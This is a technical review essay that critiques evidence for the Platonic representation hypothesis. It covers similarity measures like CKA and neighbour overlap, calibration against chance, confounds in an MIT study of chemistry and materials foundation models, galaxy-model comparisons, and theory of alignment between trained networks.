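The evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis came mainly from an experiment in which Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how far each pair of models agreed on which items were neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

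Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 model pairs, and took the best match over layers, as in the original. The widths ranged from about one-fifth to eight times the number of inputs, a range in which chance strongly affects CKA. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

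| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap (*k* = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap (*k* = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA (*k* = 10) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

These numbers describe trends, not amounts of similarity. All 204 pairs were more similar than expected by chance on both the global and local measures, with *p* below 0.05. Calibration removed most of the evidence that better language models are more similar to vision models on global measures, but it hardly changed the evidence for this trend on local measures.

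The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close they were. When the group used a version of CKA that responds only to exact distances between very close items, they found no agreement above chance for most pairs of models. They concluded that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. They write that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. Two models that matched in their whole geometry would also match in their neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one but not the reverse. Huh and colleagues based their main result on neighbours, so it still holds after calibration.

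The negative half of the conclusion is less secure. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, and the correction for searching over layers may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that the best match among shuffled data comes from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the real models agree. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they instead used a fixed layer, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The results for unbiased CKA also support this conclusion. That measure already corrects for most of the width effect, yet it showed a correlation of 0.65 until calibration also adjusted for the search over layers.

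*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a measure compares the sizes of similarities, as CKA does, or only which items are related, as neighbour overlap does, matters more than whether it is local or global. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that both models shared. This agreement remained after calibration and grew with model capability, even though the network spans the whole dataset. But such a network always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were of this kind, so most of the agreement that seemed global was agreement about nearest neighbours.

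### What this implies for the MIT scores

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* reports no permutation test. Readers can only infer from its methods and the EPFL results how its scores would fare in such a test, since neither the MIT group nor the EPFL group has published the calculation.

The MIT researchers compared only the last hidden layer of each model, so they didn't pick the best match among many layers, which could have inflated their similarity scores. The dispute over how to calibrate a best-match score therefore doesn't affect their results.

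For their main score, CKNNA, the chance level is tiny. With *k* = 25 and *n* = 50,000,

25 / 49,999 ≈ 0.0005

Two unrelated models would share one neighbour per 80 or so structures by chance. CKNNA also counts only shared neighbours, so its chance level should be about as low. An appreciable CKNNA score in the study can't be a chance result of width or sample size.

The share of inputs counted as neighbours also affects the score. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour agreement between different modalities fell as the number of inputs grew from 1,024 to millions with *k* fixed and small, but stayed stable when *k* was always 1% of the inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change in scale. Adding inputs brings each item's 25 nearest neighbours closer to it, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. The neighbours make up 0.05% of the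 inputs in the MIT study, against about 1% in the image-text test. The same score in the two studies would therefore not mean the same degree of agreement, even though chance contributes little to either score.

The study's plot of convergence on small molecules is more exposed. There the MIT researchers used distance correlation, a global measure, on only 1,000 structures. Gröger and colleagues did not test distance correlation, but they argue that measures built from all the pairwise distances generally pick up a chance level that depends on width. How high it would be depends on how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. For random embeddings that vary equally in *m* directions, the squared distance correlation expected by chance is roughly 4*m*/(*n* + 4*m*), which gives these distance correlations:

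| Directions (*m*) | 1,000 structures | 50,000 structures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The MIT researchers estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 5 for the small molecules, which suggests a chance level near the lower figure. But a curved five-dimensional surface can extend in many more than five directions, just as a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet extends in three, so the true level could be higher. It could also differ between models. A permutation test with 200 shuffles of 1,000 structures would determine the level and take little computing.

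The materials version of the plot uses CKNNA. Its chance level would be about 0.025 even with only 1,000 structures.

### Sorting by size and composition

A permutation test compares a score with what two models would get if they were unrelated. Models that receive the same molecules can easily exceed that score. If two models, built by different groups from different data, each learned only to count atoms, their agreement would be far above chance but would show very little about chemistry.

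Elemental composition is an even more likely cause of such agreement, because the MIT researchers averaged the embeddings over atoms, and that average still reflects the composition. A model that only labeled each atom by its element, with (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for oxygen and (0, 0, 1) for hydrogen, would give formaldehyde, CH₂O, an average of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which is the fraction of each element. It would give identical embeddings to ethanol and dimethyl ether, which have the same formula but different bonds. Any two models that used such labels would arrange all molecules the same way without learning anything about bonds, angles or energies. The string models might pick up much of the same information by counting letters.

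Two models could score far above chance even if their representations matched only on each molecule's formula. In a hypothetical set of 50,000 molecules, with 500 formulas and 100 molecules per formula, each molecule's 25 neighbours in each model would be a random draw from the 99 others with the same formula. The models would share about 25% of their neighbours (25/99), roughly 500 times the chance level of 0.05%. This would be highly significant under the ordinary permutation test. A stricter test, which shuffles molecules only within each formula, would raise the baseline to about 25% and show that the models shared nothing else.

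Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that two random networks can have a higher CKA than two related trained ones. They made the random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained network. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. The random networks scored higher because their first layers largely preserved the similarities already present between the images.

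Their remedy, called deconfounding, is to subtract the part of each model's similarity table that the inputs alone can predict. They build a table *K*⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs and fit it to the model's table *K* by least squares:

*dK* = *K* − α*K*⁰, where α = Σ *K*⁰ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*K*⁰ᵢⱼ)²

They do the same for the other model and compare what remains. For CKA, they also adjust the remainders to make them valid kernels. After this correction, the two trained networks scored higher than the two random ones, as one would expect (0.72 versus 0.43).

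Cui and colleagues say the distortion is worst in early layers, but another of their tests raises a problem for studies of last layers. They checked whether 50 networks trained on one set of images were more similar to a network trained on another set than random networks were to each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA found this for at most 28% of the trained pairs, while the deconfounded version found it for all of them. In the last four blocks, neither version found it for more than 4%. Late layers may specialise in their own training task, but the result shows that trained networks can have a fairly high CKA there and still be no more alike than random ones.

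For molecules and materials, *K*⁰ could hold similarities between compositions, which are available whether a model receives strings or coordinates. The MIT researchers had already counted the atoms of each element in every structure. To compare predicted energies across different versions of DFT, they fitted a linear model of energy to those counts and subtracted it. They did not apply this correction to the similarity scores, and they report no other control for composition or size. They also report that embeddings have a higher intrinsic dimension for datasets with more complex compositions, which suggests that composition affects the embeddings.

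Two arguments weaken the objection. Composition is a real property of matter on which many other properties depend, so removing it entirely would also remove some chemistry that the models had learned. And since all pairs of models received the same structures, composition alone can't easily explain why some pairs agree much more than others, unless some models relied on it much more than others. The objection is therefore stronger against treating the overall level of similarity as a sign of shared physical understanding than against the study's comparisons between pairs.

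An untrained network would help to show how much similarity comes from the inputs, because it processes the same molecules without having learned anything. The study includes a random baseline, but the researchers don't explain how they made it. Random numbers would measure only the similarity expected by chance, as shuffling would, while a network with random weights would also show what the inputs contribute. The researchers list no parameter count for the baseline and write that random embeddings of the small molecules had a much higher intrinsic dimension than those of the chemistry models. Both details fit random numbers better than an untrained network. The baseline's similarity scores appear only as shaded cells in a large matrix for the small molecules, without numbers, and the researchers left the baseline out of the tree diagram they drew from the scores. The entry labeled "Randomized"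 among the Orb V3 models, which has the same number of parameters as its trained counterpart, may be the more useful comparison, but the researchers give no score for it either.

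## Similarity between models given different kinds of data

The MIT researchers' main evidence that models given different kinds of data form similar representations comes from QM9, the dataset of small organic molecules. They gave the same 50,000 molecules to string models as text and to MLIPs as coordinates, and calculated CKNNA for every pair of models. Within each group, the models' representations were very similar. The similarity between the two groups was weaker but still clear, which led The Decoder to report that the representations line up "across input formats".

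The researchers published these scores as shaded cells in a matrix, without numbers, so readers can see which groups agree most but not by how much.

The comparison includes only three specialised string models, MolFormer, ChemBERTa and ChemGPT. ChemGPT reads SELFIES, a different notation that a program can generate from SMILES. All three models learned from PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds, so their agreement with each other is not surprising. If the researchers also counted Geom2Vec, which is doubtfully listed as a string model, the two groups would look more alike than they are.

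The similarity between string models and MLIPs is more interesting than the similarity within each group. None of the string models learned DFT energies, so a shared training task can't explain why the two groups agree. Chemical composition might still explain part of it.

Another problem is that the comparison of strings and coordinates uses CKNNA, which depends entirely on nearest neighbours. A molecule's nearest neighbours may mean less when the molecule is unlike the training data, and most of the MLIPs were trained on inorganic materials. For this reason, the researchers used distance correlation when they plotted accuracy against similarity on QM9, which they treated as out-of-distribution. The two measures ranked pairs of models similarly on small molecules, so the overall pattern probably holds.

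The information imbalance results for the same molecules are harder to reconcile with the claim in the preprint's abstract that models trained on different datasets represent small molecules very similarly. In the discussion, the researchers report that such models often learned non-overlapping information about QM9, and that some models diverged even when they took the same kind of input. The two statements can't both be true of the same pair of models at the same neighbourhood size, so agreement must vary a great deal between pairs.

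### What a string leaves out

According to the researchers, the strings and coordinates match because each QM9 molecule is close to its lowest-energy shape, so its string carries most of the relevant information. For example, a chemist can predict the relative positions of formaldehyde's atoms from its string, `C=O`, because a carbon–oxygen double bond at rest is about 1.2 ångströms long and the hydrogens sit at standard angles. The strings can also distinguish some molecules from their mirror images by recording how bonds are arranged around a carbon atom, as the @ signs do in one of the researchers' examples, `C[C@]12OC[C@H]1[C@H]1OC[C@H]12`.

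The explanation is convincing, but it limits the finding to molecules at rest. If formaldehyde's carbon–oxygen bond stretches from 1.21 to 1.5 ångströms, the energy rises sharply, but the string is still `C=O`. Developers build MLIPs to tell such shapes apart. A string model gives both shapes the same embedding, and would do the same at every step of a simulation of the molecule vibrating. On a dataset with many distorted versions of each molecule, even a perfect string model could not distinguish those versions.

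Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when one input carries less information than another, agreement between models can rise only to a cap set by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity. As a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise very detailed image captions at different lengths. Language and vision models agreed more when the captions were longer. A QM9 string is like a very detailed caption, since it leaves out little that the coordinates contain.

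### Proteins as sequences and as structures

Protein models agreed most strongly across kinds of data. On structures from the Protein Data Bank, models given amino acid sequences and models given three-dimensional structures agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best cases among small-molecule models. A protein's sequence largely determines how it folds, which is a good reason to expect this agreement.

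But every protein structure model in the study had also learned something about sequences. ProstT5 and ESM3 appear in both the sequence and structure groups, and their developers had trained them on both kinds of data, so successful training should make each model's two entries match. The other two structure models, ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN, take a structure and predict a sequence that would fold into it. The MLIPs never received SMILES strings, so the weaker match on small molecules is a better test of whether models develop similar representations independently.

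Near-duplicates in the dataset may also raise the scores. The Protein Data Bank contains many entries for the same or nearly the same protein, including hundreds for lysozyme, an enzyme found in egg white. If exactly 26 of the sampled structures were of one protein, two models that could recognise that protein would agree on all 25 neighbours of each of those structures, whatever else they had learned. Repeating the comparison without near-duplicates would show how much of the agreement remains.

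### The same molecule in two prompts

The general language models provide the study's cleanest test of how the form of the data affects similarity, because the researchers changed the form while keeping the network and its instructions the same. When DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS received the molecules as SMILES strings, their representations aligned with those of the chemistry models. When they received lists of atoms and coordinates instead, their representations were close to noise.

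The researchers also included examples of how Qwen3 continued its inputs. Given a SMILES string, it identified the notation and went through the atoms but skipped a carbon. Given the coordinates of another molecule, it misidentified the chemical formula as a malformed SMILES string and counted nine carbons in a list that contained seven. The researchers took the embeddings before the model generated any text, so these examples are only illustrations, but they are consistent with the scores.

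The coordinate prompts included each molecule's formula and the element of every atom, so a language model could have grouped the molecules by composition in both versions of the test. The near-noise result suggests that its last hidden layer didn't group them even by composition when the input was a list of coordinates.

One likely reason is that the internet text these models learned from contains many SMILES strings with explanations but few raw coordinate lists. A language model also has no built-in way to ignore a molecule's rotation. Another possible reason is the way the researchers read out the embeddings. When Huh and colleagues compared captions with images, they found a strong signal when they averaged a language model's state over all the tokens (pieces of text) it had read, but not when they used only its state at the last token. A different readout might recover more from the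 coordinate prompts, so the result for these embeddings doesn't establish that language models can't use coordinates.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that models given different kinds of data form similar representations when each model can handle its own input format and the two formats carry nearly the same information. The claim that they do so regardless of data type is too broad.

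### Intrinsic dimension

The researchers also cite intrinsic dimension as evidence. This is the number of independent ways a model's embeddings vary. Across the models trained on matter, they found values of about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25. These values are small compared with the 3 × 19 − 6 = 51 numbers needed to specify the shape of a single 19-atom molecule.

The general language models' embeddings of QM9 had a much higher intrinsic dimension than those of the models trained on materials and small molecules, and in this respect resembled random embeddings. The Decoder's report that the complexity of the representations falls within a narrow range "across all models" is therefore incorrect for the general language models.

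Two models can have the same intrinsic dimension without representing the same information, as the invented models A and C showed. If one model encoded five properties of each molecule and another encoded five different ones, all ten independent of each other, both would have an intrinsic dimension of 5, but their similarity scores would be at the level of chance. A large difference in dimension would be evidence against a common representation, and the narrow range rules out such a difference.

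In the study, OMat24 and OMol25 both have a dimension of about 10, although one contains inorganic materials and the other contains molecules. On QM9, the chemistry models have similar dimensions, but the information imbalance scores showed that many pairs had learned different information. The dimension may mostly reflect how varied the inputs are, which are the same for every model.

### From "modest" to "highly aligned"

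The researchers described agreement across kinds of data as "modest" in the two NeurIPS abstracts and "highly aligned" in the preprint. Their claims about convergence had already grown firmer between the abstracts. In the 49-model version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, they saw only "some hint" that models were converging, while in the other abstract they reported evidence of convergence to "a single, optimal representation space". The preprint's conclusion is narrower than its abstract and refers to substantial alignment on small molecules.

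Neither conference abstract gives scores, so readers can't tell whether the results changed or only the wording. Adding ten models would not change the agreement between pairs that the researchers had already compared. Both abstracts report modest agreement for molecules and materials and strong agreement for proteins, which is more informative than describing them all with a single phrase.

In support of the stronger wording, the researchers point out that their scores exceed those between language and vision models. The highest score that Huh and colleagues found in that comparison was 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this meant strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences. The two studies differ in several ways:

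| | Language and vision models | String and coordinate models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,024 images with captions | 50,000 small molecules |
| Measure | Share of neighbours in common | CKNNA |
| Neighbours per input | 10 | 25 |
| Layers compared | Best match among all layers | Last hidden layer only |

Some of these differences make the MIT scores more impressive, because the search over layers and the smaller number of inputs both favoured the language and vision models. The figure of 0.16 would probably be lower with 50,000 images, judging by the results in *Back into Plato's Cave*.

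The share of common neighbours gives every input equal weight, while CKNNA weights each shared neighbour by its kernel values. For two inputs that are close together, the centered kernel value is roughly the square of their distance from the average embedding, so a molecule that is twice as far from the average in both models counts about 4 × 4 = 16 times as much. CKNNA will therefore tend to be higher than the share of common neighbours if two models agree mainly on unusual molecules, and lower if they agree mainly on typical ones.

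The inputs are the most important difference. A Wikipedia caption might name a person or place that no one could identify from the image, and the image contains many details that the caption omits, whereas a QM9 string omits very little about its molecule. If shared information limits how much models can agree, the limit is much higher for the molecules, and the chemistry models could score higher without being any closer to it.

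### Galaxies as images and as spectra

Duraphe, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on galaxies in *The Platonic Universe*. They matched images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a ground-based telescope, with other observations of the same galaxies, including images from a second ground-based survey, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), and spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. Most of their image models had learned from everyday photographs and had little or no training on galaxies. For each galaxy, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were the same in both sets of embeddings.

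The comparisons between images from two telescopes used the same network for both. Only the comparisons with spectra used two different networks, an image model and Specformer, which was trained only on spectra. These comparisons are therefore the closest to the MIT study's comparison of strings and coordinates.

The table gives the range of scores across the image models. The researchers measured the chance level for the DESI spectra by shuffling the galaxies. The other chance levels are estimates scaled from that result, since chance overlap is inversely proportional to the number of galaxies.

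| Compared with HSC images | Galaxies | Neighbours in common | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWST images | 1,670 | 5.4–7.2% | About 0.5% |
| Legacy Survey images | 102,000 | 0.3–2.3% | About 0.01% |
| DESI spectra | 18,600 | 0.28–0.55% | 0.03–0.05% |
| SDSS spectra | 2,320 | 0.34–0.50% | About 0.35% |

The DESI spectra and the images shared few neighbours, but roughly six to fourteen times as many as expected by chance. The SDSS spectra, from an older survey, had similar scores, but these were close to chance because that set contained far fewer galaxies, which makes shared neighbours more likely by chance. Comparing raw scores from datasets of different sizes can therefore be misleading. Duraphe and colleagues had expected the SDSS embeddings to be uninformative, since Specformer learned from DESI spectra and the two surveys record light differently.

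With the SDSS spectra excluded, agreement rose in 28 of 33 comparisons when the researchers used a larger model of the same type. They took this as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that astronomers adapt existing general-purpose models instead of training their own from scratch.

In 2026, *The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, extended the study to eleven families of models and added CKA as a global measure. The larger team included all four original authors. They also tested how well a simple linear model could predict three physical properties from each network's embeddings: redshift (how far a galaxy's light has shifted to longer wavelengths), the total mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. Networks whose embeddings predicted these properties better also tended to agree more on neighbours, including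 in the comparison between images and spectra. CKA showed no such trend overall. The team concluded that their results favour the Aristotelian hypothesis that models agree on neighbourhoods but not on the whole arrangement.

The effect of model size was less clear in the extended study. Duraphe and colleagues report that the image models shared between 0.50% and 1.41% of their neighbours with Specformer. Moving to a larger model in the same family raised that share in only 10 of 21 cases, compared with 9 of 11 in the first version. Two unusual families, DINOv3 and PaliGemma, account for six of the eleven decreases. DINOv3's developers trained the smaller models to imitate the largest, while PaliGemma's larger versions have a bigger language component but the same image component. Without these two families, the share rose in 9 of 14 cases, which is still weak evidence for an effect of size.

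The astronomers went further than the MIT researchers in testing what the models agree on. For 21 pairs of image models, they removed the directions in each embedding that predicted the three physical properties, then remeasured similarity. Agreement on neighbours fell by 7% on average, and CKA fell by 21%. When they removed the same number of random directions, agreement on neighbours rose by 7% and CKA hardly changed. The physical properties therefore contribute to the similarity between the models. But both models in each pair received the same HSC images, so the experiment doesn't establish what image models share with a model of spectra.

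## Whether more accurate models are more alike

The scores for molecules, proteins and galaxies measure how similar a set of models is at one moment. Convergence is a trend in which models become more alike as they become more accurate. Ten models that all scored 0.6 with one another, whatever their accuracy, would be similar without converging. Models could also be converging while still very different, for example if their scores rose from 0.05 to 0.15 as their errors fell.

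The MIT researchers inferred convergence from the similarity scores alone in the two conference abstracts of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. The preprint adds two plots of each model's accuracy against its similarity to the most accurate model, which is the evidence such a claim needs.

The idea that good models are alike is older than the MIT study. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described an "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Huh and colleagues later found that language models that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also aligned better with a vision model.

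### Putting the energies on one scale

The MIT plots measure accuracy by how well an MLIP predicts a structure's total energy. The raw predictions aren't comparable, because most of the materials models were trained on one of two sets of DFT energies, and the two sets have different zero points for each element. A model could match one set perfectly and still differ from the other by several electronvolts (eV).

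The researchers removed most of this difference with a linear model of composition. Let *E*ᵢ be the DFT energy of structure *i* and *c*ᵢ a list of how many atoms of each element it contains. They fitted one weight per element, *w*, and a constant, *b*, then kept only what the fit failed to explain:

Δ*E*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ − (*w* · *c*ᵢ + *b*)

They did the same with each model's predicted energies *E*′ᵢ, using a separate fit for each model:

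Δ*E*′ᵢ = *E*′ᵢ − (*w*′ · *c*ᵢ + *b*′)

The corrected error is the average gap between the two remainders over *N* structures:

corrected error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ |Δ*E*ᵢ − Δ*E*′ᵢ|

An invented example has two compounds, AB and A₂B, each in two arrangements. Because there are only two compositions, the fit gives each compound the average energy of its two arrangements. All values are in eV.

| Structure | DFT | Model | DFT minus fit | Model minus fit | Gap |
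|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, first arrangement | −10.00 | −8.45 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| AB, second arrangement | −9.60 | −8.15 | +0.20 | +0.15 | 0.05 |
| A₂B, first arrangement | −16.00 | −13.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| A₂B, second arrangement | −15.00 | −12.60 | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.10 |

The model's raw error averages 2.00 eV, nearly all of it because the model's zero point is 1 eV higher for each A atom and 0.5 eV higher for each B atom. Correcting for this difference reduces the error to 0.075 eV.

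The correction is reasonable, but it can be too lenient, because a model that had misjudged every A atom by 1 eV would get the same low score. It can also be too harsh, because the two versions of DFT may disagree about more than zero points. If the version this model learned from puts the two arrangements of A₂B 0.8 eV apart and those of AB 0.3 eV apart, then the model has reproduced its training energies perfectly, and the whole 0.075 eV is a disagreement between the two versions.

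### Materials and small molecules

For materials, the researchers calculated each model's corrected error on 1,000 structures from OMat24 and compared it with the model's CKNNA score against UMA Medium, the most accurate model. UMA Medium has 1.4 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the next largest MLIP, and was trained on five datasets. Models with lower errors were more similar to it. The researchers show this in a plot, which The Decoder notes has a logarithmic error axis, but they give no correlation coefficient, so readers can judge the strength of the trend only by eye.

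For small molecules, the study used 1,000 structures from QM9 and measured similarity with distance correlation, which is more affected by chance than CKNNA. Models with lower error were again more similar to the best model. But the best model here was a conservative Orb V3 model, listed as trained only on inorganic materials.

It is odd that such a model came first on organic molecules, since UMA Medium, run in its molecular setting, had been trained on millions of them. One possible reason is that the QM9 energies come from B3LYP, a version of DFT that none of the MLIPs were trained on, so every model's error includes some difference between DFT versions. The researchers describe the composition correction only for OMat24 and don't say how they handled QM9. They take the result as a sign that the Orb model has "foundational status" for small molecules, but until someone explains the ranking,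 the molecular plot is weaker evidence than the materials plot.

### MACE-OFF, an accurate model that is different

MACE-OFF breaks the trend in the molecular plot. It is accurate on QM9 but only weakly aligned with the Orb V3 family, UMA and the other accurate models. According to the researchers, it "occupies a local optimum in representation space", while the Orb model is near the global optimum.

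A local optimum is a setting of a model's weights that no small change would improve, although a better setting exists further away. Calling one solution local and another global requires comparing them on the same objective, but MACE-OFF and the Orb model had different objectives. *MACE-OFF* (2023) describes training on electrically neutral molecules made of ten elements, with energies from a more elaborate type of DFT than PBE. Each model could be at the best possible solution to its own problem. Different training data could therefore explain why MACE-OFF differs from the materials models, but less easily why it differs from UMA, which also learned from organic molecules with a closely related version of DFT.

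The researchers support their interpretation with a second benchmark, GMTKN55, which contains 55 sets of molecular energies. The sets cover reactions, energy barriers and the weak forces between molecules. They write that Orb V3 does much better on this benchmark than MACE-OFF, and infer that MACE-OFF's representations transfer less well beyond molecules like those in QM9. Their source for this comparison is the website of Rowan, a company that tests MLIPs.

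That comparison is hard to check. In *Egret-1* (2025), a paper from Rowan, Mann, Wagen and colleagues say licence restrictions kept them from testing MACE-OFF directly, but they trained a close copy with the same data, the same architecture and nearly the same settings. The copy's weighted average error was 27.2 on the GMTKN55 subsets that suit its training data. Orb V3 also has more than one version, and the MIT researchers don't say which they mean. Its developers have released one trained on molecules, which isn't among the 59 entries.

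Mann and colleagues also retrained their copy with extra data. Adding a set of small molecules, which raised the number of distinct molecules from about 19,000 to 99,000, reduced the error to 22.3. Adding a set that included salts and molecules with unusual bonds increased the error to 63.8. A poor score on GMTKN55 can therefore come from the choice of training data and doesn't show whether a model is stuck in a local optimum.

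An accurate model that is unlike the rest would be a counterexample to the claim that all accurate models are alike. The researchers instead propose that an accurate model with weak alignment is overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to its own training data. Under that rule, no accurate outlier could count against convergence. The rule would be fair if an independent test had first identified the overfitted models. GMTKN55 could have been that test if the researchers had run all the models on it.

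### Why else the trend might appear

The materials trend could arise from training data alone. Fifteen of the MLIP entries, including the reference model, UMA Medium, were trained on OMat24. Another fifteen were trained on MPTrj, some of them also on sAlex, but not on OMat24. The first group would tend to be more accurate in a test on OMat24 structures, and also more similar to UMA Medium because they share training data with it. Accuracy and similarity would then be correlated across the two groups combined, even if they were unrelated within each group.

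The researchers' best answer is that the trend also appears within model families. The EqV2 models trained on OMat24 come in three sizes (31, 87 and 154 million parameters), as do those trained on OMat24 together with MPTrj and sAlex. The researchers report that in both sets, larger models were more accurate and more similar to UMA Medium. Architecture and data stay the same within each set, so neither can explain the trend. These comparisons also answer the objection that a few large families dominate the plot, because each family is examined separately.

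These comparisons are small, however. Three models have six possible orders, so their rankings by accuracy and by similarity would match by chance one time in six. For two independent sets, both would match one time in 36, but the researchers picked these two as examples. They write that the trend holds within every family, but few of the other families provide as clean a test. The Orb V3 models are all about the same size and differ in training data and design, and the three eSEN models differ only in their data. In the EqV2 sets, size and accuracy also rise together, so the larger models might be more similar to UMA Medium because of their size rather than their accuracy. The trend that Duraphe and colleagues found in galaxy models is ambiguous in the same way, since they plotted agreement against size.

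Another difficulty is that the researchers measured how close each model is to the best one, which doesn't establish that accurate models are close to each other. Suppose the best model represents each material by two independent numbers of equal spread, a second model has only the first number, and a third has only the second. Linear CKA is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, between the best model and either of the others, but 0 between those two. The best model in the study, UMA Medium, is large and was trained on varied data, so it might contain the information in several other models even if they have little in common.

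To check this, one could plot the similarity of each pair of models against their average error. The researchers already have the pairwise scores for OMat24. They write that weak models share little information on these materials, and point to darker dots in a plot of information imbalance. But according to the caption, the colours show similarity, not accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the dark dots are weak models.

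Some agreement between accurate models is also unavoidable. If two models' predictions for a structure are each within 0.05 eV of the DFT value, they are within 0.10 eV of each other. That agreement probably carries over to the last hidden layer, where the researchers took the embeddings. Agreement on energy can explain only part of the embeddings' similarity, because embeddings of OMat24 structures vary in about ten independent ways and the energy is a single number.

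Huh and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing language models with a vision model, which doesn't do common-sense tests or mathematics. The MIT researchers could do the same for small molecules with their existing data. If the more accurate MLIPs were also more similar to MolFormer, which was trained on strings and not on energies, neither a shared task nor the choice of the best MLIP as the reference could explain the pattern.

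Composition could still contribute to the trend, because the researchers removed it from the energies but not from the embeddings. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), which compares an Orb model with a UMA model atom by atom, warns that both receive each atom's atomic number as input, so agreement that only reflects the periodic table is not learned convergence. If the embeddings of more accurate models also encode composition more cleanly, that would account for part of the trend.

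A rising trend also doesn't establish that there is a limit. A sequence converges if it approaches a fixed point. The MIT plots have a fixed endpoint because a model's similarity to itself is always 1, so the other models will appear to approach whichever model serves as the reference. If a more accurate model with a different representation appeared next year, the researchers would have to redraw the plot around it. The logarithmic axis doesn't establish a limit either, because zero error is infinitely far along it. A better test would be whether the differences between successive best models shrink, which would require several generations of models.

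### Training the same network twice

All of this evidence comes from models that different groups built for their own purposes. Accuracy, size, data and training time vary together across these models, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Shi and colleagues propose a stricter standard, in which researchers repeat training runs under different conditions, such as varying amounts of data, and measure how often agreement between independently trained models recurs.

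Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, ran experiments of this kind on much simpler networks. They trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets drawn from one source, and measured alignment with a measure related to information imbalance. They found that equally accurate networks could differ in how well they aligned.

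Their simplest case has an exact solution. Each input is a list of *d* = 200 random numbers. The correct output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise, and a network with 100 hidden units and no non-linear step has to learn the weights. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. With *n* training examples and α = *n*/*d*, the correlation between what two such networks learn is

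ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1

ρ = α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1

Their alignment score rises with ρ and is 0 when ρ is 0. For two noise levels, the formula gives:

| Examples per input dimension (α) | ρ at SNR = 1 | ρ at SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Cleaner data always improve alignment, but adding data first eliminates it and then restores it. At α = 1, each network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. The two networks fit different noise, so they have nothing in common and make enormous errors on new inputs.

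When α is above 1, pairs of networks can be equally accurate but differ in alignment, because the error on new inputs depends on the noise and on α, but not on the strength of the signal. For example, if α is 2 and the noise is held fixed, networks at SNR 1 and SNR 5 make equally large errors, but ρ is 0.50 for the pair at SNR 1 and 0.83 for the pair at SNR 5.

This result depends heavily on the units of error. An error of the same size matters less when the signal is five times as strong. If *r* is the error the network adds beyond the noise, divided by the variance of the signal, then Umar and Laio's equations give *r* = 1/((α − 1) × SNR) for α above 1, and hence

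ρ = 1/(1 + *r*)

Measured this way, accuracy completely determines alignment as long as there are more examples than dimensions. Less accurate networks can still be more aligned when one pair has α below 1 and the other has α above 1. Networks with α = 0.5 and SNR = 5 have a relative error *r* = 0.7 and a correlation ρ = 0.36, while networks with α = 2 and SNR = 1 have a larger error, *r* = 1, but a higher correlation, ρ = 0.50. The first pair is less aligned because, with too few examples, each network learns only part of the rule and the two learn different parts.

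Umar and Laio found much the same pattern in a network with a non-linear step and 20 hidden units, although alignment no longer fell to zero at its lowest point. When they trained this network and a linear one on the same data, the linear network made smaller errors at nearly every sample size, as expected, since the true rule was linear. But neighbours in the non-linear network's representation predicted neighbours in the linear network's better than the other way round, so the non-linear network had the more informative representation despite being less accurate.

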